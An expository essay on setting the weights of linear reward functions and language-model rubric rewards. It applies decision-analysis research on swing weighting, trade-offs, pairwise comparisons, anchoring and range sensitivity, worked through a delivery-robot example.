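# Eliciting the weights of linear reward models: lessons from decision analysis

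## Weighted sums in decision analysis and in reward functions

Decision analysis is a set of methods for helping people choose between options that differ in several respects, such as houses that differ in price, size and distance from the city centre. Its simplest method, the weighted sum, is to score each option in each respect, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Designers of AI systems write reward functions, which turn an outcome into the number that the system learns or plans to maximize. Many reward functions are also weighted sums, so someone has to set their weights.

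Decision analysts have asked people for such weights since the 1970s and have measured the errors in their answers. Their findings are useful to reward designers because the two sums are the same formula in different units. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* already treats designing utilities and designing rewards as a single job. The difference in units is easy to overlook, but it matters because when the range of outcomes changes, a weight can stay correct in one set of units and become badly wrong in the other.

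### The additive value function

Decision analysts call a measured property of an outcome an attribute. Reward designers call it a feature, and "feature" will do for both. The decision analyst's weighted sum is the additive value function, which Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, writes as

v(a) = Σ kᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, vᵢ(a) is its score on feature i, and kᵢ is the weight of that feature. Analysts differ over whether scores should run to 1, 10 or 100. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, scales each vᵢ from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best and makes the weights sum to 1. An option with the worst level of every feature therefore gets a total of 0, and an option with the best level of every feature gets 1.

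The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) credits the first complete account of the method to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which extended the theory of choice under uncertainty to outcomes with several attributes. People were using weighted sums before the book. In 1972 a planning committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms, gave weights to twelve corporate goals, from retained earnings to staff training. Keeney, who later worked on the problem with a Woodward-Clyde vice-president, listed four shortcomings of the result. The first was that the committee had assigned its weights without explicitly considering each attribute's range, the distance between its worst and best levels.

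The psychologist Ward Edwards wanted a method that a busy official could learn quickly. In *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, a report that became a 1977 paper, Edwards (1976) set out a ten-step routine called SMART and acknowledged that its equation was "nothing more than the formula for a weighted average". But he required equal differences between the products of weight and score to represent equal changes in desirability. For example, a gain of 0.1 from a lower house price must be exactly as desirable as a gain of 0.1 from a larger house.

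That requirement fixes the meaning of a weight. If every score runs from 0 to 1, then kᵢ is the value of moving feature i from its worst level to its best while the other features stay fixed. Decision analysts call this improvement the swing. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares weights to exchange rates between currencies, and regards "how important is this criterion relative to that one?" as a meaningless question, although people answer it readily. The numbers they give are importance weights, which are stated with no range in view. The British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family buying a car. If asked about safety in the abstract, the family will rightly give it a large weight. But if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, the swing is negligible and the weight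 should be small.

### The linear reward

A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds, with the features usually left in their natural units:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The vector φ contains the features of an outcome, measured in minutes, cents or metres, and w contains their weights. Each wᵢ is therefore a per-unit weight, the value of one more minute or one more cent.

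This form owes much of its popularity to research on the reverse problem of inferring what reward would explain observed good behaviour. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed a version of that problem in control theory in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were the first to formulate it for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step, in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) approximated the reward by a linear function of features where there were too many possible states to list. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of storing a car's average speed as a feature instead of its location at every moment.

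In an additive value function vᵢ may be a curve, which seems to distinguish it from a linear reward. For example, extra floor space in an office is worth a lot up to a point and rather little after that. A linear reward can also represent this if the designer builds the curve into the feature, using "usefulness of the floor space" instead of "square metres". According to Shi and Knox (2026) in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Ng and Russell did this themselves. The curves may also matter less than expected. Edwards held that straight lines are close enough whenever more of a feature is always better, or always worse, and reported that total scores from straight lines typically correlate above 0.99 with totals from the true curves. The value functions below are all straight lines.

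Shi and Knox's process for building a linear reward follows advice from Keeney's later work to decide what one values before looking at the alternatives. For a vehicle, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" both serve the objective of minimizing cost, which the designer can measure in dollars per trip. The designer can measure time by trip duration in seconds and comfort by a satisfaction score, and can use peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy for collisions. The last step is to infer the weights from a person's choices between pairs of hypothetical trips. Shi and Knox point out that only the direction of the weight vector w matters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trips unchanged. A designer with four features therefore has three ratios to find.

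The second use looks quite different. Developers increasingly train language models with a rubric reward: a second model, acting as judge, checks an answer against a list of written criteria, and a formula turns the verdicts into a single number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard formula as a normalized weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

cut off at 0 and 1. Each sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and a criterion that describes something to avoid carries a negative weight. Leave the negative ones aside and this is Keeney's additive value function exactly, with scores from 0 to 1 and weights that sum to one after the division. It also shares a property of every weighted sum, which is that good marks in one place make up for bad marks in another. Under equal weights, a medical answer earns as much for a reminder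 to stay hydrated as for getting the urgency of the case right.

A rubric weight is the value of a swing, because it covers the whole change from "not met" to "met". The consequences of that change depend on the question. Failing to recommend urgent care harms a patient with chest pain far more than a patient with a mild cold. A designer who copies a criterion and its weight from one set of questions to another assumes that the difference between a pass and a fail has the same value in both.

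### Converting per-unit weights into range weights

To illustrate the conversion, suppose a delivery robot's trips last 10 to 30 minutes, use 20 to 60 cents of energy, and involve 0 to 4 close passes, in which the robot comes uncomfortably near a person. The true penalties are 1 for each minute, 0.25 for each cent spent on energy, and 10 for each close pass, and the reward is minus their total.

Write wᵢ for the size of a per-unit weight, ignoring its sign, and Rᵢ for the range of the feature. Taking feature i from its worst level to its best is then worth wᵢRᵢ. For the robot the three swings are worth 1 × 20 = 20, 0.25 × 40 = 10 and 10 × 4 = 40. A trip that has covered only the fraction vᵢ of the way from worst to best has gained wᵢRᵢvᵢ, so the reward of any trip is

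r = r(worst) + Σ wᵢRᵢvᵢ

where r(worst) is the reward of a trip with the worst level of every feature, here −85. Subtract that constant and divide by the sum of all the swings, which is 70. What remains runs from 0 to 1 and has the form Σ kᵢvᵢ, with

kᵢ = wᵢRᵢ / Σ wⱼRⱼ

Each kᵢ is a range weight, the value of a feature's whole swing as a share of the total for all features. The robot's range weights are 0.286 for time, 0.143 for energy and 0.571 for close passes.

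Neither subtracting a constant nor dividing by a positive number can change which of two trips comes out ahead. Take a quick trip of 12 minutes, 30 cents and 3 close passes, and a careful one of 25 minutes, 40 cents and 1 close pass. They cost 49.5 and 45. Their values on the 0 to 1 scale are 0.507 and 0.571. The careful trip wins both times. (The dropped constant is harmless because each trip gets one score. A designer who paid the reward out at every time step could not add or remove a constant so freely, since longer trips would collect it more often.)

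Per-unit weights are proportional to kᵢ/Rᵢ, so a range weight quoted without its range doesn't determine how much a unit counts. Woodward-Clyde's committee gave professional development a weight of 0.05 over a range of 0 to 2 percent of the firm's fees, and incentive pay a weight of 0.06 over a range of 0 to 8 percent. If value rises evenly over each range, a percentage point of fees counts for 0.025 when spent on professional development and 0.0075 when spent on incentive pay, more than a threefold difference even though the two weights are nearly equal. The committee may have believed professional development was worth that much more per point, but it had not explicitly considered the ranges when it chose the weights, so the agreement would have been something of a coincidence.

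### Local and global scales

The discussion so far has taken the worst and best levels as given, but analysts can choose them in two ways. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options being compared, while a global scale has end points set independently of those options. Monat illustrates both with three televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a local scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest scores 10, the middle one 8.3 and the most expensive 0. If the buyer instead decides that $4,000 scores 10 and $6,000 scores 0, the televisions score 4.75, 4.6 and 4.0. The $150 price range therefore spans all 10 points of the local scale but only 0.75 points of the global one.

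Edwards's routine used a global scale, running from the minimum to the maximum plausible value. According to the British manual, global and local scales both have merits. Global scales can take in new options later without rescaling, but they require extra judgements about where the ends should be, and, according to the manual, their weights are harder to construct.

It also says that the choice between a global and a local scale should make no difference to the ranking of options. Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, reject this with a made-up counterexample that has four options and four criteria weighted 0.25 each. Moving from a global to a local scale swapped the top two options.

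The manual is right if the weights are adjusted when the scale changes, and Martin and Mazzotta are right about what happens if they are not. On the global scale, their criteria spanned 100, 70, 65 and 75 of the 100 possible points. For linear scores, Monat's correction is to multiply each weight by r/R, the new range over the old one, and then rescale the weights to sum to one. Equal global weights then become local weights of about 0.32, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.24, and the swap disappears. Martin and Mazzotta left all four at 0.25, which implicitly changed the value of a unit on every criterion. Their warning is still fair, because they found published studies that did not specify which scale was used.

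### The robot in a crowded district

The operator moves the robot to a crowded district, where trips take as long and use as much energy as before, but the number of close passes ranges from 0 to 40. Each minute still lowers the reward by 1 and each close pass by 10. The swing on close passes is now worth 400, and the three swings total 430.

| Feature (invented figures) | Cost per unit | Range, first district | Range weight | Range, crowded district | Correct range weight |
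|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1 | 10 to 30 | 0.286 | 10 to 30 | 0.047 |
| Energy, cents | 0.25 | 20 to 60 | 0.143 | 20 to 60 | 0.023 |
| Close passes | 10 | 0 to 4 | 0.571 | 0 to 40 | 0.930 |

Per-unit weights can stay fixed when the environment changes, but range weights on a local scale have to change with it. The range weight on time has to fall by a factor of six, although nothing about time has changed, because its swing is now a smaller share of a larger total.

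If the designer rescales the features to the new district but keeps the old range weights, a close pass counts for 0.571/40, or 0.0143, and a minute for 0.286/20, also 0.0143. The robot will then accept one more close pass to save little more than a minute, when the true exchange rate is ten minutes. The quick trip now outscores the careful trip by 0.893 to 0.700, although neither trip has changed and the true costs still favour the careful one.

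This can happen without anyone deciding to do it, because some software automatically rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the latest data. Morton warns that such normalization does not represent anyone's preferences. Keeping the old scale with the old weights would have been safe, although the scores would look odd (a trip with 40 close passes gets −9 on a scale built for 0 to 4). A global scale of 0 to 40 from the start would also have been safe, if the designer had anticipated trips with that many close passes.

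The arithmetic favours per-unit weights, but it starts from true costs, and a designer has only what people say or choose. Someone who answers "how important are close passes?" may have no range in mind, and in most of the experiments Monat reviews, people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. Even a price per pass may reflect only the situations its author was picturing. For this reason, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the robot treat a designer's weights as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The operator still needs to know which weights to trust in the second district, and why.

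## How decision analysts elicit and check weights

An analyst setting the delivery robot's weights would first find out what the operator wants from the robot. Suppose the operator says it should avoid braking hard. Keeney advises asking "why is that important?" about each answer. The operator might say that hard braking startles people nearby, and then that people should feel safe around the robot. If the operator has no further reason to give, feeling safe is an objective in its own right, and gentle braking is only a means to it. A robot rewarded for gentle braking could earn that reward while passing so close to pedestrians that they feel unsafe.

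The opposite question, "how would you achieve that?", leads from broad aims down to things one can measure. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, contrast this top-down route with a bottom-up one, in which the analyst starts from the options at hand and asks what distinguishes them. They suspect that the bottom-up route produces features that fit the present problem closely but do not carry over to new ones. This conjecture should worry a designer whose robot will move to a new district. If no trip in the first district crosses a busy road, nobody comparing those trips will think of listing road crossings.

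People forget objectives with either method, and a feature forgotten in a reward function gets a weight of zero. Morton and Fasolo describe experiments by Bond and colleagues in which people typically listed about half as many objectives as they recognized as relevant once they saw a list. Many analysts therefore use a generic checklist as a prompt.

Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book sets several requirements for the final set of features, including that the set should be complete, each feature should be measurable in practice, and no two features should count the same thing. "Close passes" becomes measurable once the designer fixes a distance, say one metre. If the designer then adds "pedestrians who step aside", and stepping aside matters only because the robot came too close, the reward penalizes one event twice and gives closeness more weight than intended. Features can be correlated without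 double counting if each matters for its own reason. Longer trips use more energy, for example, but the operator minds the delay and the electricity bill separately.

### Direct rating and swing weighting

The quickest way to get weights is direct rating. The analyst asks the person to split 100 points among the features, or to give each feature a number, then divides each answer by the total so that the weights sum to one. This method assumes the person has the right range in mind for each feature, although a question about importance alone doesn't specify those ranges.

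*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) tested a version of Edwards's SMART that takes the attributes' ranges into account. The person ranks the importance of improving each attribute from its worst level to its best, gives the least important improvement 10 points, and scores the others upwards from there.

Swing weighting starts from the other end. The analyst tells the robot's operator to imagine being stuck with a trip that is as bad as possible in every respect: 30 minutes, 60 cents of energy and 4 close passes. Which feature would the operator move to its best level first? The operator picks close passes, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points. Next comes cutting the trip to 10 minutes, which the operator considers half as valuable an improvement, so it gets 50. Cutting energy to 20 cents gets 25. The points total 175, and the range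 weights are

100/175 = 0.571, 50/175 = 0.286, 25/175 = 0.143

Dividing each by its range gives 0.143 for a close pass, 0.0143 for a minute and 0.0036 for a cent, a ratio of 10 to 1 to 0.25, which matches the true weights in the earlier example. The method recovers them because this operator answers perfectly, which requires judging that saving 20 minutes is exactly half as good as avoiding four close passes. People often rank improvements, but they rarely have to say that one is half as good as another.

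### Trade-offs and prices

The trade-off method replaces points with choices. The person compares two imaginary outcomes that differ in only two features, and adjusts one feature until neither outcome is better. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the usual form, in which every question involves the feature with the most valuable swing. For the robot that is close passes:

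*Trip A takes 10 minutes, uses 60 cents of energy and has 4 close passes. Trip B takes 30 minutes, uses 60 cents of energy and has fewer close passes. How many close passes would make B exactly as good as A?*

Say the operator answers 2. A feature at its worst level contributes nothing to the total, so trip A is worth k(time) and trip B is worth k(passes) × v(2), where v(2) is the score for two close passes. On a straight line from 4 passes to 0, v(2) is 0.5. Since the trips are equally good,

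k(time) = 0.5 × k(passes)

In a second question, trip A takes 30 minutes, uses 20 cents and has 4 close passes. The operator answers 3 close passes, which scores 0.25, so k(energy) = 0.25 × k(passes). The weights must sum to one, so k(passes) is 1/1.75, or 0.571, k(energy) is 0.143 and k(time) is 0.286. In general, finding the weights for n features takes n − 1 answers.

The answer is a level partway along a range, so the analyst has to know the value curve before working out any weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that this is the only method they compared whose weights depend on the shape of the curve. If going from 4 close passes to 2 brought 70 percent of the benefit of going from 4 to 0, the same answer of 2 would make the weight on time 0.7 of the weight on close passes, instead of 0.5. The adjustable feature also needs a fine enough scale. An operator whose true answer is 2.4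 close passes has to round it or think in averages over many trips.

In pricing out, the analyst puts everything in money by asking, for example, how much more the operator would spend for a trip with no close passes instead of 4. With the true costs, the answer is 160 cents, and the price of saving 20 minutes is 80 cents. The energy swing is already in money, at 40 cents. The total is 280 cents, so the shares are again 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. For a linear reward, the prices are more useful than the shares because dividing each price by the size of its swing gives a per-unit weight, such as 40 cents per close pass or 4 cents per minute.

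The price has to mean the same thing throughout, though, including well beyond the 20 to 60 cents that trips cost. It also should not depend on which way round the analyst asks the question, but in practice it can. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, asked 53 people about buying a CD player. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16 when they stated the most they would pay to cut an hour's travel, but about $40 when they stated the longest they would travel to save $20. A reluctance to give up much of whatever the question asks for, whether money or time, would explain both figures. A designer who priced the robot's minutes by asking the question only one way round would not notice the discrepancy.

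### Ranks and pairwise ratios

Some analysts doubt that people can supply ratios at all, and ask only for a ranking of the swings. The rank-order centroid formula then gives the feature in place i, out of n, the weight

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

This is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, with each set counted equally. With three features, the weights are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, which are very close to the true weights for the robot in its first district.

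The centroid weights came close to the correct ones by luck. In the crowded district, where the number of close passes runs from 0 to 40, the ranking of the swings is the same, so the formula gives the same three weights. The correct weight on close passes there is 0.930. Dividing the centroid weights by the new ranges makes a close pass count for only 1.1 minutes instead of the correct ten. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the features are in importance, so the formula has to assume it.

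The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) instead collects a ratio for every pair of features. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen give its question as "Which one of these two attributes is more important, and how much more important?" The person answers in whole numbers from 1 to 9, each with a verbal label. The answers fill a table of ratios, and the analyst usually takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, the set of weights that multiplication by the table only rescales. If the robot's operator says that close passes matter 2 times as much as time and 4 times as much as energy, and time 2 times as much as energy, the ratios are consistent and the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Because the question is about importance, a person may answer it without thinking of any range.

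Verbal labels cause a separate problem, because the number each label stands for depends on the scale. "Strongly more important" means 5 on the standard scale but 2.33 on a "balanced" scale, which spreads the resulting weights more evenly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave different people different scales and found that they used the verbal labels about equally often on both. People were evidently responding to the words, so the scale's designer determined the numbers their answers stood for.

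Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method reduces the number of pairwise comparisons needed for ten features from 45 to 17. The person picks the most and least important features, then compares the most important with all the others and all the others with the least important, again usually on a scale from 1 to 9 (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2026, *Best-Worst Disaggregation*). The analyst then finds the weights that minimize ξ, the largest gap between the person's answers and the corresponding ratios of weights.

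Suppose the operator says that close passes matter 2 times as much as time and 4 times as much as energy, but that time matters 3 times as much as energy. Two times three is six, not four, so no weights fit all the answers. The best compromise is 0.544 for close passes, 0.331 for time and 0.125 for energy, and it misses each stated ratio by 0.35. The size of ξ thus measures how badly the answers conflict. Brunelli and colleagues are careful to add that these questions concern relative importance, whereas the ratio of two weights in an additive value function is a rate of substitution. A later variant, the best-worst trade-off, keeps the two reference features but uses trade-off questions. (Brunelli and colleagues' own proposal is to fit weights to judgements of whole options, an approach with its own literature.)

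### The same people, different weights

If people answered perfectly, all these methods would give the same weights, except the centroid formula, which would match the others only by chance. In practice, the weights differ from method to method. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 subjects weight attributes of possible nuclear waste repositories in the United States by four methods: SMART-style ratio judgements, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out. They compared the methods on three tests, and no method did best on all three.

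The first was internal consistency, or whether a person's rankings agreed with their numerical answers within one method. Trade-offs did worst on this. The second was agreement between methods. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, while the ratio and swing methods agreed best with each other. The third was agreement with weights that managers at the Department of Energy had given, which Borcherding and colleagues called external validity. Pricing out did best on this, and the ratio and swing methods did poorly enough for the researchers to doubt their usefulness.

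This result is weak evidence that pricing out is the most accurate method, because the managers' weights are a doubtful standard. The subjects may have held different values from the managers, and if the managers were used to thinking in money, the comparison favoured pricing out. The result casts more doubt on treating agreement between methods as evidence of accuracy. Ratio and swing judgements agree well with each other, but in both the person assigns points to features, and shared habits in using points could produce that agreement even if neither set of weights is right. Borcherding and colleagues recommended combining pricing out with trade-offs in which an analyst works through the inconsistencies interactively.

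Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen studied those habits directly in 407 subjects, most of them students. Each subject thought of three jobs they might take, chose two to five criteria, and weighted them by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and AHP in random order. On average, the top criterion received 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second with direct rating, swing weighting or trade-offs, a little more with SMART, 2.2 to 2.4 times with AHP on the balanced scale, and nearly 4 times with AHP on its standard scale. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that trade-offs gave the most important attribute more weight than swing or direct judgements did, a result that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen could not reproduce.

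Their explanation is that subjects prefer round numbers. In swing weighting, 62 percent of subjects used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44 percent did. Someone who scores two features 100 and 80 may well score three features 100, 80 and 50, which raises the ratio of largest to smallest from 1.25 to 2 only because a third feature was added. Round numbers may also explain why the ratios are larger in SMART. SMART subjects score upward from 10, and the next multiple of ten is 20, which doubles the weight. In swing weighting they score downward from 100, and the next multiple is 90, which lowers the weight by only a tenth.

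Subjects rarely gave scores outside the range from 10 to 100, and in swing weighting only 2 percent gave any feature fewer than 10 points. They had picked the criteria themselves and presumably left out trivial ones, so people may not avoid low scores in general. If they do, this is a problem for the robot in the crowded district, where the correct swing scores are 100 for close passes, 5 for time and 2.5 for energy. An operator who won't go below 10 will score them 100, 10 and 10, and a close pass will then count as much as 5 minutes instead of 10. AHP's standard scale doesn't include the correct ratio of 40 to 1 between close passes and energy.

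Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen concluded that practitioners can choose whichever method they like, provided that they watch for these effects and preferably use more than one method. That seems a little lax, since all five methods picked the same best job for only 69 percent of subjects. For the rest, the choice of method could change which job came out best. Subjects were about equally satisfied with the scores from each method, so their satisfaction doesn't help in choosing between them.

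### Anchoring and equalizing

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a visible number or level and adjust too little. Swing weighting starts at 100 and works down, so anchoring should leave the minor features with too many points. SMART starts at 10 and works up, so anchoring should leave the major features with too few. Either way, the weights should come out too equal. In a 2021 experiment summarized by Sun and colleagues, Rezaei used a task with known correct weights and found that both methods gave the less important features too much weight and the more important ones too little.

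Decision analysts call a drift towards equal weights equalizing bias, and anchoring is only one possible cause. Morton and Fasolo describe a general tendency to spread weights, values or probabilities fairly evenly over whatever categories the analyst presents. In 2024 Rezaei and colleagues reported that the best-worst method produces less equal weights than SMART or swing weighting. They attribute this to the method having one anchor at each end. However, the standard AHP scale also produces less equal weights, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results suggest that much of that spread comes from the numbers the scale assigns to its verbal ratings. A wider spread is an improvement only if the original weights were too equal, so the 2021 experiment, which had known answers, is stronger evidence.

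Trade-off questions have no starting score, but Sun and colleagues argue that they still contain an anchor. In the usual form, the person improves the most important feature from its worst level until the improvement matches the full swing of another feature. Someone who stops too soon understates the value of that other feature's swing. The analyst can also use the least important feature as the reference, so that the person improves each of the other features until the improvement matches the least important feature's full swing. Stopping too soon then overstates the value of the feature being improved, because it implies that a small improvement in that feature is worth as much as the least important feature's whole swing.

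They tested this on 336 people from six European countries, who were choosing an apartment by rent (€600 to €1,500), commuting distance (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 m). Each person answered both kinds of question, and the researchers sorted the features by that person's own ranking. These were the average weights:

| Reference feature in the questions | Most important feature | Middle feature | Least important feature |
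|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both, in the best-worst trade-off | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The middle feature's weight rose by about a fifth when the reference feature changed, and for one person the two weights differed by 0.66. The shifts went in the predicted directions. The experiment varied the reference feature but not the starting level, so it is stronger evidence that the choice of reference affects the weights than that anchoring causes the effect.

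Sun and colleagues also conclude that the best-worst trade-off reduces the bias, since its weights mostly lie between the other two sets. But a calculation that fits both sets of answers at once will tend to produce weights between those two sets whatever the true weights are, and with three features the weight of the least important one must equal its value in the second row. Nobody knows these people's true weights, so the result doesn't establish that the bias fell. Combining the two directions is still sensible, and the gap between the two sets of weights gives some idea of the error.

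### Redundant questions

The robot's operator has answered two trade-off questions, which is just enough to fix three weights. Any two answers within the ranges would have produced a set of weights, so the analyst needs a third question to expose a mistake. Trip A takes 30 minutes, uses 20 cents of energy and has 4 close passes. Trip B takes less time, uses 60 cents of energy and also has 4 close passes. The analyst asks how long B must take to be exactly as good as A. The earlier answers imply 20 minutes, because they make the whole energy swing worth 10 minutes. If the operator says 25, the swing is worth only 5 minutes, and at least one of the three answers has to change.

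Such conflicts are normal. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked their subjects for every pairwise trade-off and measured inconsistency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the answers don't constrain the weights at all). Inconsistency averaged 0.15 with three features, 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. Of the 373 subjects, 35 gave an answer implying that a feature they had chosen themselves was worth nothing. Another 36 were perfectly consistent, but they had all declared every feature equally important, which suggests that consistency alone doesn't show that someone has thought about the question.

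An analyst who finds a conflict shows it to the person and asks which answers to change. Keeney and Raiffa, quoted by Baron, argue that this need not push people into answers they do not believe, because people are usually surer of some answers than others, and this "degree of fuzziness" leaves room to resolve the conflict. The person can usually reach a coherent set by revising the answers they are less sure of and keeping the firm ones. Keeney and Raiffa admit that the analyst would have a serious problem if all the answers were firm and still conflicted.

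Baron tested this with judgements about health. In one experiment, 63 people compared side effects of treatment, such as nausea and hair loss, three judgements at a time. If a first condition is half as bad as a second, and the second is half as bad as a third, then the first should be a quarter as bad as the third. The direct judgement of the first against the third tended to be too high, by about 6 percent on average. People then had to make the three answers consistent before they could continue. A button beside each answer moved it towards consistency, and people chose which answers to move.

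Halving the duration or probability of a side effect should halve its judged badness, giving a ratio of 0.5. The ratio averaged 0.526 before the adjustment and 0.505 afterwards. The buttons could have produced some of this improvement automatically, since they more often pointed in the direction that helped. But people also moved their answers further when the required change made them more sensitive to duration and probability than when it made them less sensitive, which the buttons alone would not explain.

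In a second experiment, Baron suggested consistent answers without requiring people to accept them. Fifty-eight people first judged health conditions one comparison at a time, then answered again with the three related comparisons shown together. Some screens also showed a consistent version of their earlier answers. For example, suppose an operator judges the energy swing to be 50 percent as important as the time swing, the time swing 50 percent as important as the close-pass swing, and the energy swing 40 percent as important as the close-pass swing. The first two answers imply that the third should be 25 percent. Baron's formula spreads the correction over all three answers and suggests 58, 58 and 34 percent.

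For the direct judgements, the answer for the extremes was initially too high by a factor of about 1.8. The factor fell to 1.2 when people saw the three questions together for a second time, and to 1.1 with the suggestion. Most of the improvement came before anyone was told what a consistent answer would be. This is encouraging for Keeney and Raiffa, and a designer can easily copy the procedure by putting related questions on one screen and asking them again.

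Baron claims only that the procedure yields usable, consistent answers, but he cites an earlier study whose results go further. He and his colleagues found that different ways of measuring health values agreed better with each other after people had made their answers within each method consistent, and that people raised no serious objections to the adjustments. There would be little reason to expect better agreement if the checks had only made arbitrary numbers consistent.

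The last check is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the weights to find the point where the decision changes. The robot's careful trip takes 13 minutes longer than the quick one and uses 10 cents more energy, but has two fewer close passes. If a minute has a weight of 1 and a cent has a weight of 0.25, the extra time and energy are equivalent to 15.5 minutes, so the careful trip is better as long as avoiding a close pass is worth more than 7.75 minutes. The operator said it was worth ten, which leaves less room for error than it seems to. An operator who started at 100 and adjusted too little, scoring time and energy at 70 and 40 instead of 50 and 25, would send the robot on the quick trip. The analyst therefore knows which answer to recheck, and can leave alone any weight that would have to be wildly wrong to change the decision.

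### Weights in rubrics for language models

People who write rubrics for a language model's answers often just put a number beside each criterion, which is direct rating. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) checked such weights in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents at a computer's command line. For each task, a language model, GPT-5.5, played a panel of five experts and judged in each role whether each criterion was essential. The panel for a task on emergency cardiac care, for example, included an ambulance service's medical director and an interventional cardiologist.

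The researchers turned the votes into a score from −1, when nobody calls a criterion essential, to 1, when everybody does, and compared the ranking by votes with the ranking by weight. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two agreed completely. The average was 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, so those rubrics tended to put more weight on the criteria that the panel considered less necessary. (In the other 12 the panel had given every criterion the same score.)

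This is weak evidence about whether the panel or the expert is wrong. A simulated panel can misjudge a task as easily as an expert can misjudge a weight, and five yes-or-no votes give only a coarse ranking. The panel's question also has an old flaw, since it asks about importance without specifying a swing. An essential criterion may still deserve a modest weight if the usual way of failing it does little harm.

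The low correlation shows that two reasonable-looking ways of judging importance can produce very different rankings, and an essential criterion can end up with little effect on the score. On average, an answer that failed only the lightest of the criteria the panel considered essential would keep 95 percent of the available score. A designer can test any such weight with a version of the trade-off question, by showing the expert two answers, each failing a single, different criterion, and asking which is worse. If the expert picks the answer that the rubric scores higher, at least one of the two weights needs review.

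## Weights that do not change with the range of outcomes

When the delivery robot moves to the crowded district, its operator could answer the weighting questions again instead of keeping the old range weights. Close passes now range from 0 to 40 per trip instead of 0 to 4, so the weight on them should rise from 0.571 to 0.930. Decision analysts have tested this kind of adjustment many times and found that people usually adjust much too little. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how the analyst words the question.

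### Measuring the adjustment

According to the range principle, a feature's weight must grow in proportion to its range if each unit keeps its value. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) then rescale all the weights to sum to one again, as Monat does when a scale changes.

The rescaling makes errors awkward to measure, because a weight that is already close to 1 has little room to rise. The range sensitivity index (RSI), which comes from von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, gets around this by using odds. The odds of a weight k are k/(1 − k), the feature's weight relative to all the others combined. If only one range changes, the correct odds change in exact proportion to it. The index is then

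RSI = (stated odds − old odds) / (correct odds − old odds)

An RSI of 1 means the person adjusted the weight fully, 0 means they did not adjust it, and a negative value means they adjusted it in the wrong direction.

The old odds on close passes are 0.571/0.429, or 1.33, and the correct new odds are 13.33. Suppose the operator raises the weight from 0.571 to 0.75. The stated odds are then 3, so the RSI is 1.67/12, or 0.14. The operator has made only about a seventh of the required adjustment, even though the change in weight looks large.

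### Experiments on stated weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt taught 24 psychology students to use SMART, Edwards's point-scoring method. The students then weighted six features in each of two problems, choosing an apartment and choosing a site for a liquefied natural gas plant. Afterwards they repeated the weighting with one range changed in each problem. For example, the number of break-ins per year might run from 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 20. The students were explicitly instructed to take ranges into account.

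Four students could not follow the procedure. The other 20 produced 40 revised weights, and 19 of these moved in the right direction, about as many as would be expected by chance. Only one of the 40 was correct. One student had given environmental damage a weight of 0.278 and should have raised it to 0.328 when the range widened, but lowered it to 0.267.

The required changes were small, typically under 20 percent, so ordinary variation in repeated judgements could have hidden a real adjustment. The errors in the students' revised weights changed which option ranked best in only 3 of the 40 cases.

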